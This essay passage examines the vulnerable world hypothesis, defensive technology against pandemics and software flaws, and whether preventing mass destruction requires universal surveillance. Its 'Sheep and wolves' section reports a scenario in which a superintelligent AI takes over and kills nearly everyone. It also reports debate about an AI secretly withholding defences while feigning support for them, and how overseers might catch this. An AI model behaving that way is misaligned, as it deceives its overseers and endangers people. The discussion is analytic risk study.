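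Some of the layers would take more than four years to build, and several would be much weaker if the United States acted alone. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which is encouraging only if work on the layers starts soon.

### When chokepoints fail

Checks at a few points can't control a material that is already everywhere. Bostrom imagines an atomic bomb that is easy to make from materials such as glass, and checking every buyer of glass would mean checking everybody. He writes that restricting access works well against some threats, but cannot work when too much of the economy needs the ingredients or when people already have them at home.

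Even a scarce material may not stay scarce, because new suppliers appear. In 1995 American drug agents shut down two companies that had provided more than half of the chemicals used to make illegal methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from about 90 to 20 per cent, but the price was back to normal within four months. A control on biological materials should last longer than that, because would-be mass murderers have no paying customers to attract replacement suppliers. But new suppliers also appear to serve ordinary science, and each one has to join the system of checks before it gives people a way round them.

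Countries that do not adopt screening rules are a similar problem. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign DNA companies that want American customers would have to meet them. That seems likely to work for large exporters, but less likely for companies that sell only at home. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives, which would leave fewer places without screening.

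The weak point in checks on AI is models that anyone can download. Vetting a company's customers and reading their conversations does not stop someone who runs an equally capable model on their own machine. If downloadable models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they did on the UK institute's cyber tests in 2025, withholding an ability from the public delays access by less than a year, unless the developers of open models remove it too. A DNA supplier can screen an order regardless of which model helped the customer write it. Compulsory screening of DNA orders is therefore more urgent than checks on AI, and the methods, willing companies and draft laws for it already exist.

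## Could better defences make control over people unnecessary?

Screening catches only attackers who have to place an order, whereas protecting potential victims also works against attackers unknown to any supplier or police force. For example, ventilation that removes most germs from a building's air makes it harder for anyone to spread a disease there. If such defences were good enough, governments would have much less reason to watch their citizens.

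### Protection before danger

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, coined the term differential technological development for the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but possible to influence which technologies arrive first. Where protection cannot come first, Bostrom would still try to shorten the delay before it arrives, so that people rely on luck and temporary measures for less time.

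It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and an aggressor could keep a vaccine for its own side. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, collects such cases and points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies now looks odd. It included superintelligent AI, which Bostrom thought could help to control nanotechnology, and surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. Nielsen doesn't dismiss the idea of favouring protective technologies, and flame-retardant building materials are a clear example of one. But he thinks anyone who funds "defensive" research should get independent opinions on whether it is defensive, and should keep checking.

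### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a narrower idea of good protection than Bostrom. In *d/acc*, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, but only if they work without giving more power to a central authority. Bostrom could count a worldwide monitoring system as protective if it lowered the risk, but Buterin would reject it because the people in charge are often a source of risk themselves. He points out that governments funded the kind of research that may have caused Covid-19, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

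He also thinks free societies depend on defence being easy. Where attack is easy, people live in danger until somebody strong enough takes charge, and that person may never give up power.

To show what he hopes for, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Filters and ventilation already clean most indoor air, and pocket devices warn people when the virus is present. Only about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, but that is enough to end the outbreak in two months without anyone having to identify who started it.

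Buterin relies less than Bostrom on holding technology back. He thinks a general slowdown would do humanity great harm and reward whoever cheated. The objection he found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety, was that these defences could take decades to build while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. His first answer is legal liability for the people who use, supply or build AI. Although he is a leading advocate of defence, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working, while home computers would be exempt.

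### The comparison with fire

Almost anyone can buy matches and use them to burn down a house. Societies accept this risk because they have made houses harder to burn, with better materials, alarms, sprinklers, fire brigades and building codes. Nielsen offers this as a model for handling dangerous technology. He writes that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, but the study he cites, by Jun Zhuang and colleagues, includes losses from fires in that total. Protection alone came to about $270 billion, or 1.6 per cent of national output. American fire deaths fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to 3,300 in 2014 while the population grew by nearly half, although a decline in smoking also contributed.

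Nielsen compares AI companies' efforts to train models to refuse dangerous requests with trying to make a match that cannot start a harmful fire. He thinks it is better to make everything around the match less flammable. But matches and lighters have been made safer too. Manufacturers replaced matches that lit on any rough surface, and since 1994 American rules have required cigarette lighters to be difficult for small children to operate. These changes prevent accidents but do not stop arsonists, whom the police still have to catch. Fire safety therefore combines safer products, protected buildings and some policing, with most of the money spent on protection.

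Fire also does not spread from one continent to another, but an epidemic in a country with poor defences can reach every other country.

### Four defences against disease

Defences against disease are the best developed, and the most useful ones don't depend on guessing what an attacker might make. Any pathogen has to get into the body, and one that spreads widely leaves traces that instruments can find. *The four pillars*, a plan based largely on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, combines protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and fast medical treatments. It estimates that, with a concerted effort, the first three could offer widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, though the evidence for the individual measures is uneven.

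Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads before it makes people noticeably ill. HIV, for instance, circulated for decades before doctors recognised it. Ordinary laboratory tests look for a known sequence, so they miss new organisms. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and can reveal an organism that nobody was looking for. The plan's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow a thousandfold in a month, so the system would have to notice the disease when about one person in 1,000, or eight million people, had been infected. *The four pillars* puts the cost of a first version below $100 million a year. Sewage monitoring has not yet given the first warning of a new pandemic, but it has worked against a known virus. It found poliovirus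 in London in 2022 before anyone there was paralysed, and the authorities offered children extra vaccine doses.

Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill germs in indoor air. In a Lima hospital, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. They reported in 2009 that 35 per cent of the animals caught the disease from untreated air, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on. Results have been weaker where people move about. A trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, tested lamps in shared areas, where they couldn't prevent infections caught in bedrooms. There were about a tenth fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference that could have been chance.

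Protecting every building permanently would be expensive, so *The four pillars* also describes emergency measures. One is to fill rooms with vapour from triethylene glycol, a chemical the gas industry already uses. The vapour seems to kill germs and be safe to breathe, but it needs more study. Another is a guide that would help ordinary people turn a building into a clean shelter within two weeks. Developing and testing the guide might cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

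The plan's preferred protective equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. A good one lets in no more than one particle in a hundred. It costs less than $50, works for six months on one set of filters and lasts more than ten years in storage. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two wearers cut the number of particles passing between them by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Between 12 million and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. The plan is to buy 30 million respirators for under $500 million, which assumes a price below $17 each. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion.

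Masks work only while people wear them. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in rural Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that a campaign of free masks and encouragement raised proper use from 13 to 42 per cent and cut confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 cases by about 9 per cent. Those were simple cloth and surgical masks, and people would presumably be more careful with a much deadlier disease. But everyone has to take a mask off to eat and sleep, so the plan also needs protected buildings.

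Vaccines have the strongest evidence. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. Their main weakness is delay. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to be able to produce a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days, and asked donors for $3.5 billion for its 2022–26 programme. But an infection that doubled every three days unchecked would go from one case to eight billion in about 100 days. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but other defences are still needed to slow the spread while a vaccine is being produced.

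In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these partial defences would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number down to one or slightly less, about the level at which an outbreak stops growing.

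This leaves very little margin, and it assumes that everyone has the defences. If only half of all indoor spaces had clean air, and people split their time equally between clean and untreated spaces, transmission would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5 per cent of its previous level. The factor of four would shrink to 1.6 and the combined factor to about seven, and measles would keep spreading. The Lima experiment suggests that Buterin's factor of four is realistic for a single room, but the Australian trial suggests that it is far too high for a population that spends much of its time in untreated rooms.

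Mirror bacteria would be much harder to stop. They might persist in soil, water and dust, so masking infected people would not cut off the source. *The four pillars* also expresses less confidence that ordinary respirators would protect people working outdoors. Buterin says his argument does not cover mirror bacteria.

### A world built to resist pandemics

Much stronger protection may be possible with enough money. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, describes a civilisation in which no pandemic could take hold. He expects sequencing to become cheap enough to check the air in individual buildings, perhaps by analysing the water that condenses in air conditioners. He thinks many countries could have enough capacity for continuous monitoring by 2050.

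Shulman also imagines homes and workplaces protected like laboratories at biosafety level 4, the strictest level, where staff wear sealed suits and the air is heavily filtered. When he was writing, such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, compared with about $1,000 for a typical home in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, giving every American 100 square feet would cost $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, and growing food indoors would add a great deal to that. Shulman thinks mass production could cut the price severalfold. He guesses that some rich countries could manage the project with years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War, but that governments will not attempt it while the threat is speculative.

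If robots and AI made the world many times richer, people might pay for sealed buildings just to have cleaner air. Spending on protection would also rise if biological attacks became more common, which would limit the danger. Shulman therefore thinks biological risk may go through a "time of perils" lasting years or decades and then fall almost to zero. If Shulman is right, later centuries would be much safer, at least from disease, and this would weaken Thorstad's objection that saving one century gains little if every later century is equally dangerous.

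His defences would still involve some control over people. He gives the example of Vò, an Italian town that tested nearly all its residents early in 2020 and isolated those who were infected. He says the share infected fell from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent in ten days, but the study later published in *Nature* reported a fall from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent. Isolation restricts people because they are ill, and it ends when they recover. The authorities don't need to know what those people believe or intend.

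### Why markets supply too little protection

The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output by 2024. Spending $1 billion on respirators, detection and shelters looks like good value by comparison, but no business can charge customers for preventing a catastrophe.

Companies provide safety when an accident quickly and visibly harms their own customers. A crash is terrible for an airline's business, and Nielsen notes that the chance of a passenger dying has fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets work less well when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with pollution. Epidemics also harm other people, so companies have too little reason to pay for defences against them. Suppose that filtering the air in its office costs a firm $1,000 a year, saves it $600 in sick leave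 and saves other people $2,000 by preventing infections that staff would have passed on. The total benefit would exceed the cost by $1,600, but the firm would lose $400.

Economists call this kind of protection a public good, since people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Stockpiles are also hard to sustain because demand disappears between emergencies. Prestige Ameritech, a Texan mask maker, expanded during the 2009 influenza pandemic and nearly went bankrupt when the orders stopped. The American government handed out about 85 million respirators from its stockpile during that pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

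Governments can buy such protection themselves or require it through rules like fire codes. For computer systems, Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. All these measures are a kind of control, but they apply to buildings, budgets and machines. An inspector can check a ventilation system without learning anything about the private lives of the people inside.

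### Software flaws: finding and fixing

Defence may have its best long-term prospects in computer security, because a software company can test its product before attackers see it. Buterin expects that developers will eventually use AI to find all the serious flaws in a program before they release it. He accepts that developers will stay careless with unimportant software, and that some flaws arise because people cannot say exactly what they want. His evidence includes a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend line comes from a survey he had an AI tool compile. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts.

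*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* is more cautious. AI could give average criminals hacking skills that are now rare, but it can also help defenders, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more.

Software is still far from secure. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but if that share stays constant, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number they exploit.

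Maintainers are fixing software flaws more slowly than AI is finding them. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, though the list may omit some fixes. A large company can work much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand each report, write a correction and make sure it breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the correction. When two AI models broke into the UK institute's simulated network, its software did not have the latest updates.

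Buterin's forecast could still be right, since it is about what happens once developers find flaws before release. But this evidence shows that the transition could be dangerous, because AI finds old flaws within hours, while hospitals and power companies may run the affected software for years.

### Sheep and wolves

Buterin's slogan for his strategy is to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI takes over the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely change. He argues that if one AI could cover the plains with factories, its weaker rivals could surely install air filters to protect against the diseases.

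He argues that an AI in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it, though he doesn't claim that humanity would win such a war easily. The same reasoning would apply to a government, but not to someone who wants to die. Defences would have to stop that person's attack, because the risk of failure wouldn't deter it.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers when there is a choice, but says that often there isn't. Societies hunt down murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and he thinks that attack generally beats defence when superintelligent AI is involved. The most important thing would then be to make sure that the most powerful AIs have good aims,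 since weaker ones could not protect people against them. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal defensive assistants that Buterin wants never exist.

Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind the leading AI would lose. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, replied that building physical things on a large scale takes years, so a six-month lead should not be decisive. He also suggested that a company could catch an AI quietly holding back useful defences by asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would disagree about whether this was suspicious.

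Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people will build defences in time even when they can. Some users have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk them out of those delusions. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research. The United States did not ban federal funding for it until more than six years after the pandemic began.

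Defenders also have to protect every area, because an attacker may need only one way through. If defences had a 90 per cent chance of holding in each of five independent areas, such as disease, software and drones, the chance of holding in all five would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. A defensive AI would also have to obey the law, which an attacker can ignore. The need to protect every area matters most when the attacker can try every method. A lone person with one kind of expertise cannot search for the weakest area, so good defences against disease would remove much of the danger from individuals even if other areas remained exposed.

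Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree less than it may appear. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, and that defences have a better chance if superintelligent AI comes later. Buterin wants to slow its development. Both oppose relying on a single dominant AI.

### Could AI make the danger worse first?

Some people want to build superintelligent AI quickly so that it can protect humanity from engineered diseases. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this would backfire. Nobody can currently make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because biologists don't understand enough. By speeding up biology in general, AI would also speed up the discovery of the knowledge needed for such a weapon. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, a capability that might otherwise have arrived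 in the 2120s could arrive by 2036, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people can put defences in place. Suppose a weapon takes 20 years of research at today's pace, while the defence against it takes ten years of research and another 15 to install. The weapon comes in year 20 and the defence in year 25, which leaves five dangerous years. If AI makes research ten times faster but installation no faster, the weapon comes in year 2 and the defence in year 16, so the dangerous period grows to 14 years. If robots also make installation three times faster, the defence comes in year 6 and the dangerous period shrinks to four years.

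The essay goes too far in saying that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant because any advance raises the risk from zero to something above zero. That new risk could be very small or very large, depending on the defences people already had. One reader objected that the argument accounts for AI accelerating biology but not the institutions that manage it. Another suggested steering AI towards monitoring and protection, which might gain a lot of time without stopping progress altogether. Some defences, such as respirators and air filters, already exist and could be adopted without waiting for AI.

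The essay also doubts that AI could ever remove the risk completely while people remained free to do biology. It argues that an AI could rule out every dangerous experiment only by controlling all research, which would amount to controlling society. This follows only if nothing can protect people after a dangerous experiment has succeeded. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was running the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, thinks such protection is possible. He says that nuclear weapons get through however much the defender spends, but he does not believe this is true of biology, where some protection could be surprisingly cheap and would at least gain time.

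If he is right, societies can defend against the most plausible way for a small group to kill millions, and they can do so without knowing who the attackers are. But no building code can protect a city from a nuclear bomb, so Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be different. Nielsen calls a destructive recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented, and he thinks it plausible that some kind of self-replicating machine could be one. Bostrom likewise says that putting protection first cannot solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage even after technology has matured. To protect themselves from such a recipe, people would have to prevent its discovery, control what it requires or stop everyone who tried to use it.

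## Does it follow that everyone would have to be watched?

If a destructive recipe is already public, its ingredients are in every home and no defence works, the only option left is to stop each attacker before they finish. Bostrom reasons from cases like this to preventive policing on a scale that no country has attempted. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but they are roughly these:

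1. Continued invention may produce a recipe that is both easy to follow and ruinous.
2. Its ingredients may be too common for anyone to control.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and no threat of punishment would deter them.
4. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, attempts to change people's motives and protective inventions would each fail against some recipes of this kind.
5. Extremely reliable preventive policing would work against most of them.
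6. A civilisation that wants protection against whatever recipe turns up therefore needs such policing, and needs it everywhere.

Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for general protection against inventions of this type. He accepts that narrower measures, such as monitoring scientists in some laboratories, can help against particular dangers, and in practice he would start with those. But he worries that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long.

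He also offers the argument as one consideration among several. He claims only that the reason for wanting a system for watching everyone gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. He lists several drawbacks of surveillance, including the help it could give to despotic regimes, but he doesn't weigh them against the benefits or decide whether more surveillance would be good overall. Some critics have nevertheless treated the argument as a plan, or accused him of thinking that even a small chance of a vulnerable world would justify watching everyone.

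### Would fewer attackers be enough?

Policing would matter less if fewer people wanted to cause mass destruction, but Bostrom doubts that reducing their number would help much. He estimates that halving it would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type 1 risk. This estimate assumes that we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation.

Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale that runs from one to the number of willing attackers and covers *m* powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers shortens that scale by log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.30 powers of ten, and so removes a share of 0.30/*m* of the risk. That is 10 per cent if *m* is 3 and 5 per cent if *m* is 6. If one person in a million is willing, or 8,000 people, *m* is about 3.9 and the share is about 8 per cent. Halving the risk would require shrinking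 the group by a factor of about 32 if *m* is 3 and 1,000 if *m* is 6.

This calculation assumes that everybody in the group will act and succeed, but at present attempts are rare and usually fail. Suppose that a single success would be enough for devastation, and that successes would come once in a thousand years on average. The chance of at least one in a century would be 9.5 per cent, and halving the number of attackers would lower it to 4.9 per cent. If successes came once in ten years on average, the same halving would lower the chance only from over 99.99 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom's pessimism therefore fits a world in which mass destruction is already easy, but while it is still hard, reducing the number of people who want it could be well worth the effort.

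Ćirković proposes to do this through deradicalisation. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, because experience can turn someone into a potential mass murderer. He thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies are an important cause of such changes, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

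Neither the novel nor the scholarship Ćirković cites on the nihilism of totalitarian movements shows how common such people are. But if he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stopped 90 per cent of attempts would still reduce the danger unless it made attempts at least ten times as common. One that stopped only 30 per cent would increase the danger if it made attempts more than about 43 per cent more common.

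The motives of attackers also matter. The essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* distinguishes terrorists who want a political result from people who want destruction for its own sake. Governments can sometimes bargain with the first group but not the second. The second group is far smaller, though, and the essay infers that its members are probably less capable. That seems right on average, although Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists. The essay also points out that mass destruction already looks feasible on paper and some people want it, yet it still hasn't happened. Either it is harder than it looks, or the people who want it are less competent than feared, or existing precautions work better than expected. Each explanation weakens the case for watching everybody now, though a much easier method could undermine all three.

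### How reliable would the policing have to be?

Whether everyone would have to be watched depends on the baseline risk. Let *λ* be the average number of attacks a year that would devastate civilisation if nobody stopped them, and *f* the share that the police stop. The chance of at least one success in a century is 1 − e<sup>−100*λ*(1 − *f*)</sup>. For that chance to stay near 1 per cent, *f* has to be about 1 − 0.0001/*λ*.

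| Devastating attacks a year without policing (*λ*) | Chance of at least one in a century | Share the police must stop to bring it down to about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | None |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Each time the baseline rises tenfold, the share of attacks that the police can miss falls to a tenth of what it was. Detectives in many countries fail to solve a large fraction of murders, even though they have a body to start from. Stopping 99.9 per cent of plots before anything has happened would require a very different kind of policing.

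Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. Righetti's model gave a 0.15 per cent yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic, rising to about 1 per cent with much more helpful AI. Keeping the chance of such an epidemic to 1 per cent per century would mean stopping about 93 per cent of them at the lower rate and 99 per cent at the higher. But a typical epidemic in his model killed 2.5 million people, far fewer than Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion. If one such epidemic in a hundred were bad enough to devastate civilisation, the present rate of devastating attacks would be 0.000015 a year. That is below the first row, so keeping the chance of a devastating attack to 1 per cent per century would require no extra policing.

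Other precautions also reduce the share of attacks that the police have to stop. Suppose *λ* is 0.01, and checks on materials and better defences together prevent 90 per cent of attacks from succeeding. The police then have to stop 90 per cent of the rest, whereas on their own they would have to stop 99 per cent of all attacks. A measure that is far too weak to solve the problem alone can therefore still remove the need for universal monitoring. Bostrom shows that each alternative would remove only part of the risk, but he doesn't estimate how much would remain if governments used all of them together.

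The level of control needed also depends on how much damage each attacker can do. If 8,000 people tried to use a recipe over a century, and one success could kill billions, keeping the risk of that to 1 per cent would mean missing no more than about one attempt in 800,000. If each success killed a million people instead, it would take 1,200 of them to reach the threshold for devastation, so stopping just over 85 per cent of attempts would keep the death toll below it. That would still be a failure of policing, and the world economy would probably collapse well before a thousand cities were destroyed. But the case for near-perfect control is much stronger for a self-spreading weapon than for the "easy nukes" Bostrom uses to introduce the problem.

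### Would watching some people do?

Apart from attacks they learn about by luck or from a tip, the police can stop only those whose planners they watch. If stopping 90 per cent is enough, they can leave a tenth of potential attackers unwatched, but if they have to stop 99.9 per cent, they can miss only one in a thousand. Even then, they don't have to watch everybody if few people are able to carry out an attack. Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people, or one in 90,000, could currently engineer a virus. There is a case for watching everyone only if almost anyone could carry out an attack.

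Even then, governments might try to pick out the most likely attackers. Bostrom mentions that they could put monitoring devices only on "individuals of heightened concern", keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment, or lock up anybody who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities were lost, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

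With 8,000 real plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The world's prisons already hold around 11 million people, so the number is appalling but manageable. Finding the right people would be much harder. If one person in a million is a potential attacker, the authorities need evidence that makes someone about 10,000 times likelier than average to be one just to reach a probability of 1 per cent. Collecting such evidence might require information about nearly everyone. The authorities would still miss attackers who gave no sign of their intentions, however many innocent people they put on the list.

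The time an attack takes to prepare also matters. Bostrom writes that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on this time, on how visible the preparations are, and on whether the police can tell them apart from permitted behaviour. In his example, five semi-skilled people work for a year on a biological weapon. If ordinary policing had a 20 per cent chance of noticing them each month, the probability of catching them would be 1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 93 per cent. The same policing would almost certainly miss one person who needed only an afternoon.

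Ordinary policing is therefore weakest against recipes that are quick, need only one person and use common materials. These would also be the hardest for universal surveillance to stop. If assembling the weapon took ten minutes, a system that monitored everyone would have ten minutes to detect it and get someone there. The argument for watching everyone is strongest for recipes in between, which leave too little trace for detectives but take long enough for a constant observer to intervene.

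### Why one country could defeat the scheme

A pathogen released in one country can reach all the others, so surveillance in most of the world might not be enough. Bostrom writes that if a biological recipe were so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of continuous surveillance or some other way to prevent misuse almost perfectly. A state might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Even if it were admirably run in other ways, he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would endanger the rest of the world far more.

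Suppose that without policing there would be 0.1 devastating attacks a year, that every other country stops all of its own, and that a country with 1 per cent of the world's population refuses to take part. If its people are no more dangerous than average, 0.001 attacks a year will still succeed, and the risk of at least one over a century is 9.5 per cent. For a country as small as Iceland, with about 0.005 per cent of the population, the risk would be only about 0.05 per cent if no would-be attackers moved there. But they would have every reason to move, so even a tiny country could pose a serious risk.

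This is why Bostrom thinks general protection requires strong global governance as well as strong policing. Somebody would have to be able to make a reluctant government comply. This wouldn't require a world government with power over everything, since an institution could have authority over only the most dangerous technologies. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose the scheme in an emergency would be enough, even if nobody thought it legitimate.

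The history of nuclear disarmament gives little reason to expect states to agree. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and by Bostrom's estimate the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The states that would be hardest to coerce include those with large nuclear arsenals, so trying to force them to close a gap in the surveillance could start a nuclear war, which surveillance does nothing to prevent. Bostrom concedes in a note that progress on policing could make global coordination harder, or progress on coordination could make policing harder, and that either could leave civilisation more vulnerable than before.

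### Why the system might have to come first

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after a real danger appears. A reliable system would take many years to build, and winning political support for it would also take time. The warning might be very short. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or even hours to respond.

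If a recipe led to one devastating attack every ten years on average, and a surveillance system took ten years to build, there would be a 63 per cent chance of an attack before the system was ready. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that having the capacity would carry some of the dangers of using it, since a later government could switch it on. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might keep governments from building a worse one in a panic.

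Building early has a practical weakness that he doesn't discuss. A system can't recognise preparations for an attack without a description of them, and nobody has one before the discovery. Cameras and a rapid-response force could be in place beforehand, but somebody would have to add the description once the recipe was known. If the ingredients were as ordinary as glass and batteries, that description would almost be the recipe, and officials would have to distribute it without letting it leak. This is Szilard's dilemma again, though far fewer people would need to know the secret than if governments relied on public cooperation.

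The argument for building mass surveillance early is strongest if recipes for dangerous technologies appear suddenly and anyone can use them at once. If only specialists could use a new recipe for the first few years, governments could watch those specialists while building broader surveillance or, better, installing a defence.

### Are there other ways out?

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but he thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime and suspects that "there are other ways out". He doesn't list them because, he explains, ideas are easy to generate and he could not yet tell which was the most promising. He regards Bostrom's proposal as an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is close. His suspicion alone doesn't show that there are alternatives, but critics have proposed several.

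Protective inventions are the most obvious alternatives to surveillance. Good enough vaccines, masks or improvements to the immune system could protect people from a biological weapon as well as surveillance would, so critics conclude that surveillance isn't necessary. Bostrom's defenders answer that this objection doesn't address his argument, because a Type 1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it is. Anyone who assumes such a vulnerability has therefore already assumed that protections like masks won't be enough.

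The defenders are only partly right. The definition rules out defences that would have arrived anyway, because devastation would then not have been extremely likely, but it leaves room for defences that people could develop if they made an unusual effort. A government that learned of a new danger and spent a trillion dollars on clean air might remove the danger without watching anybody.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is stricter than the definition of a Type 1 vulnerability. It describes capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition" of weak policing, weak global governance and varied motives. Filtering the air changes none of these, so if filters would be enough, the hypothesis is false for the technology they protect against. Where the hypothesis is true, its wording implies that only better policing, stronger global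 governance or a change in people's motives will help. The need for stronger control therefore follows almost by definition, and the dispute is over whether any technology fits the description, which Bostrom leaves open.

Some critics go further and argue that the safest policy is to invent faster, so that protection arrives sooner. If ten future inventions, including a weapon and its antidote, arrive one at a time in random order, the weapon comes before the antidote half the time. If they arrive in two batches of five, that happens only 28 per cent of the time, because the two often arrive together. Even then, people may not be safe, because a weapon may have to work only once and in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The critics can reply that a true antidote is one cheap enough to reach people in time, but then they need evidence that every weapon has such an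 antidote, and they have none.

Ćirković adds that settlements in space would let part of humanity survive almost any disaster on Earth, though he grants that they are unlikely soon. They would protect against extinction much better than against devastation as Bostrom defines it, since a billion people could still die on Earth. Ćirković also accepts that something like universal surveillance could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

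Surveillance might also not be sufficient. A government able to prevent every attack might not bother to, or might have other priorities. Many states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they have the power to stop. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make some of these problems trivial, which is true but assumes that the governance would be effective. Surveillance could also make people careless. *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* warns that a system that seemed to work would weaken the case for vaccines, shelters and other preparations, so an attack it missed would do more damage. The essay argues for several overlapping protections rather than a single one whose failure would be disastrous.

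### When the argument would succeed

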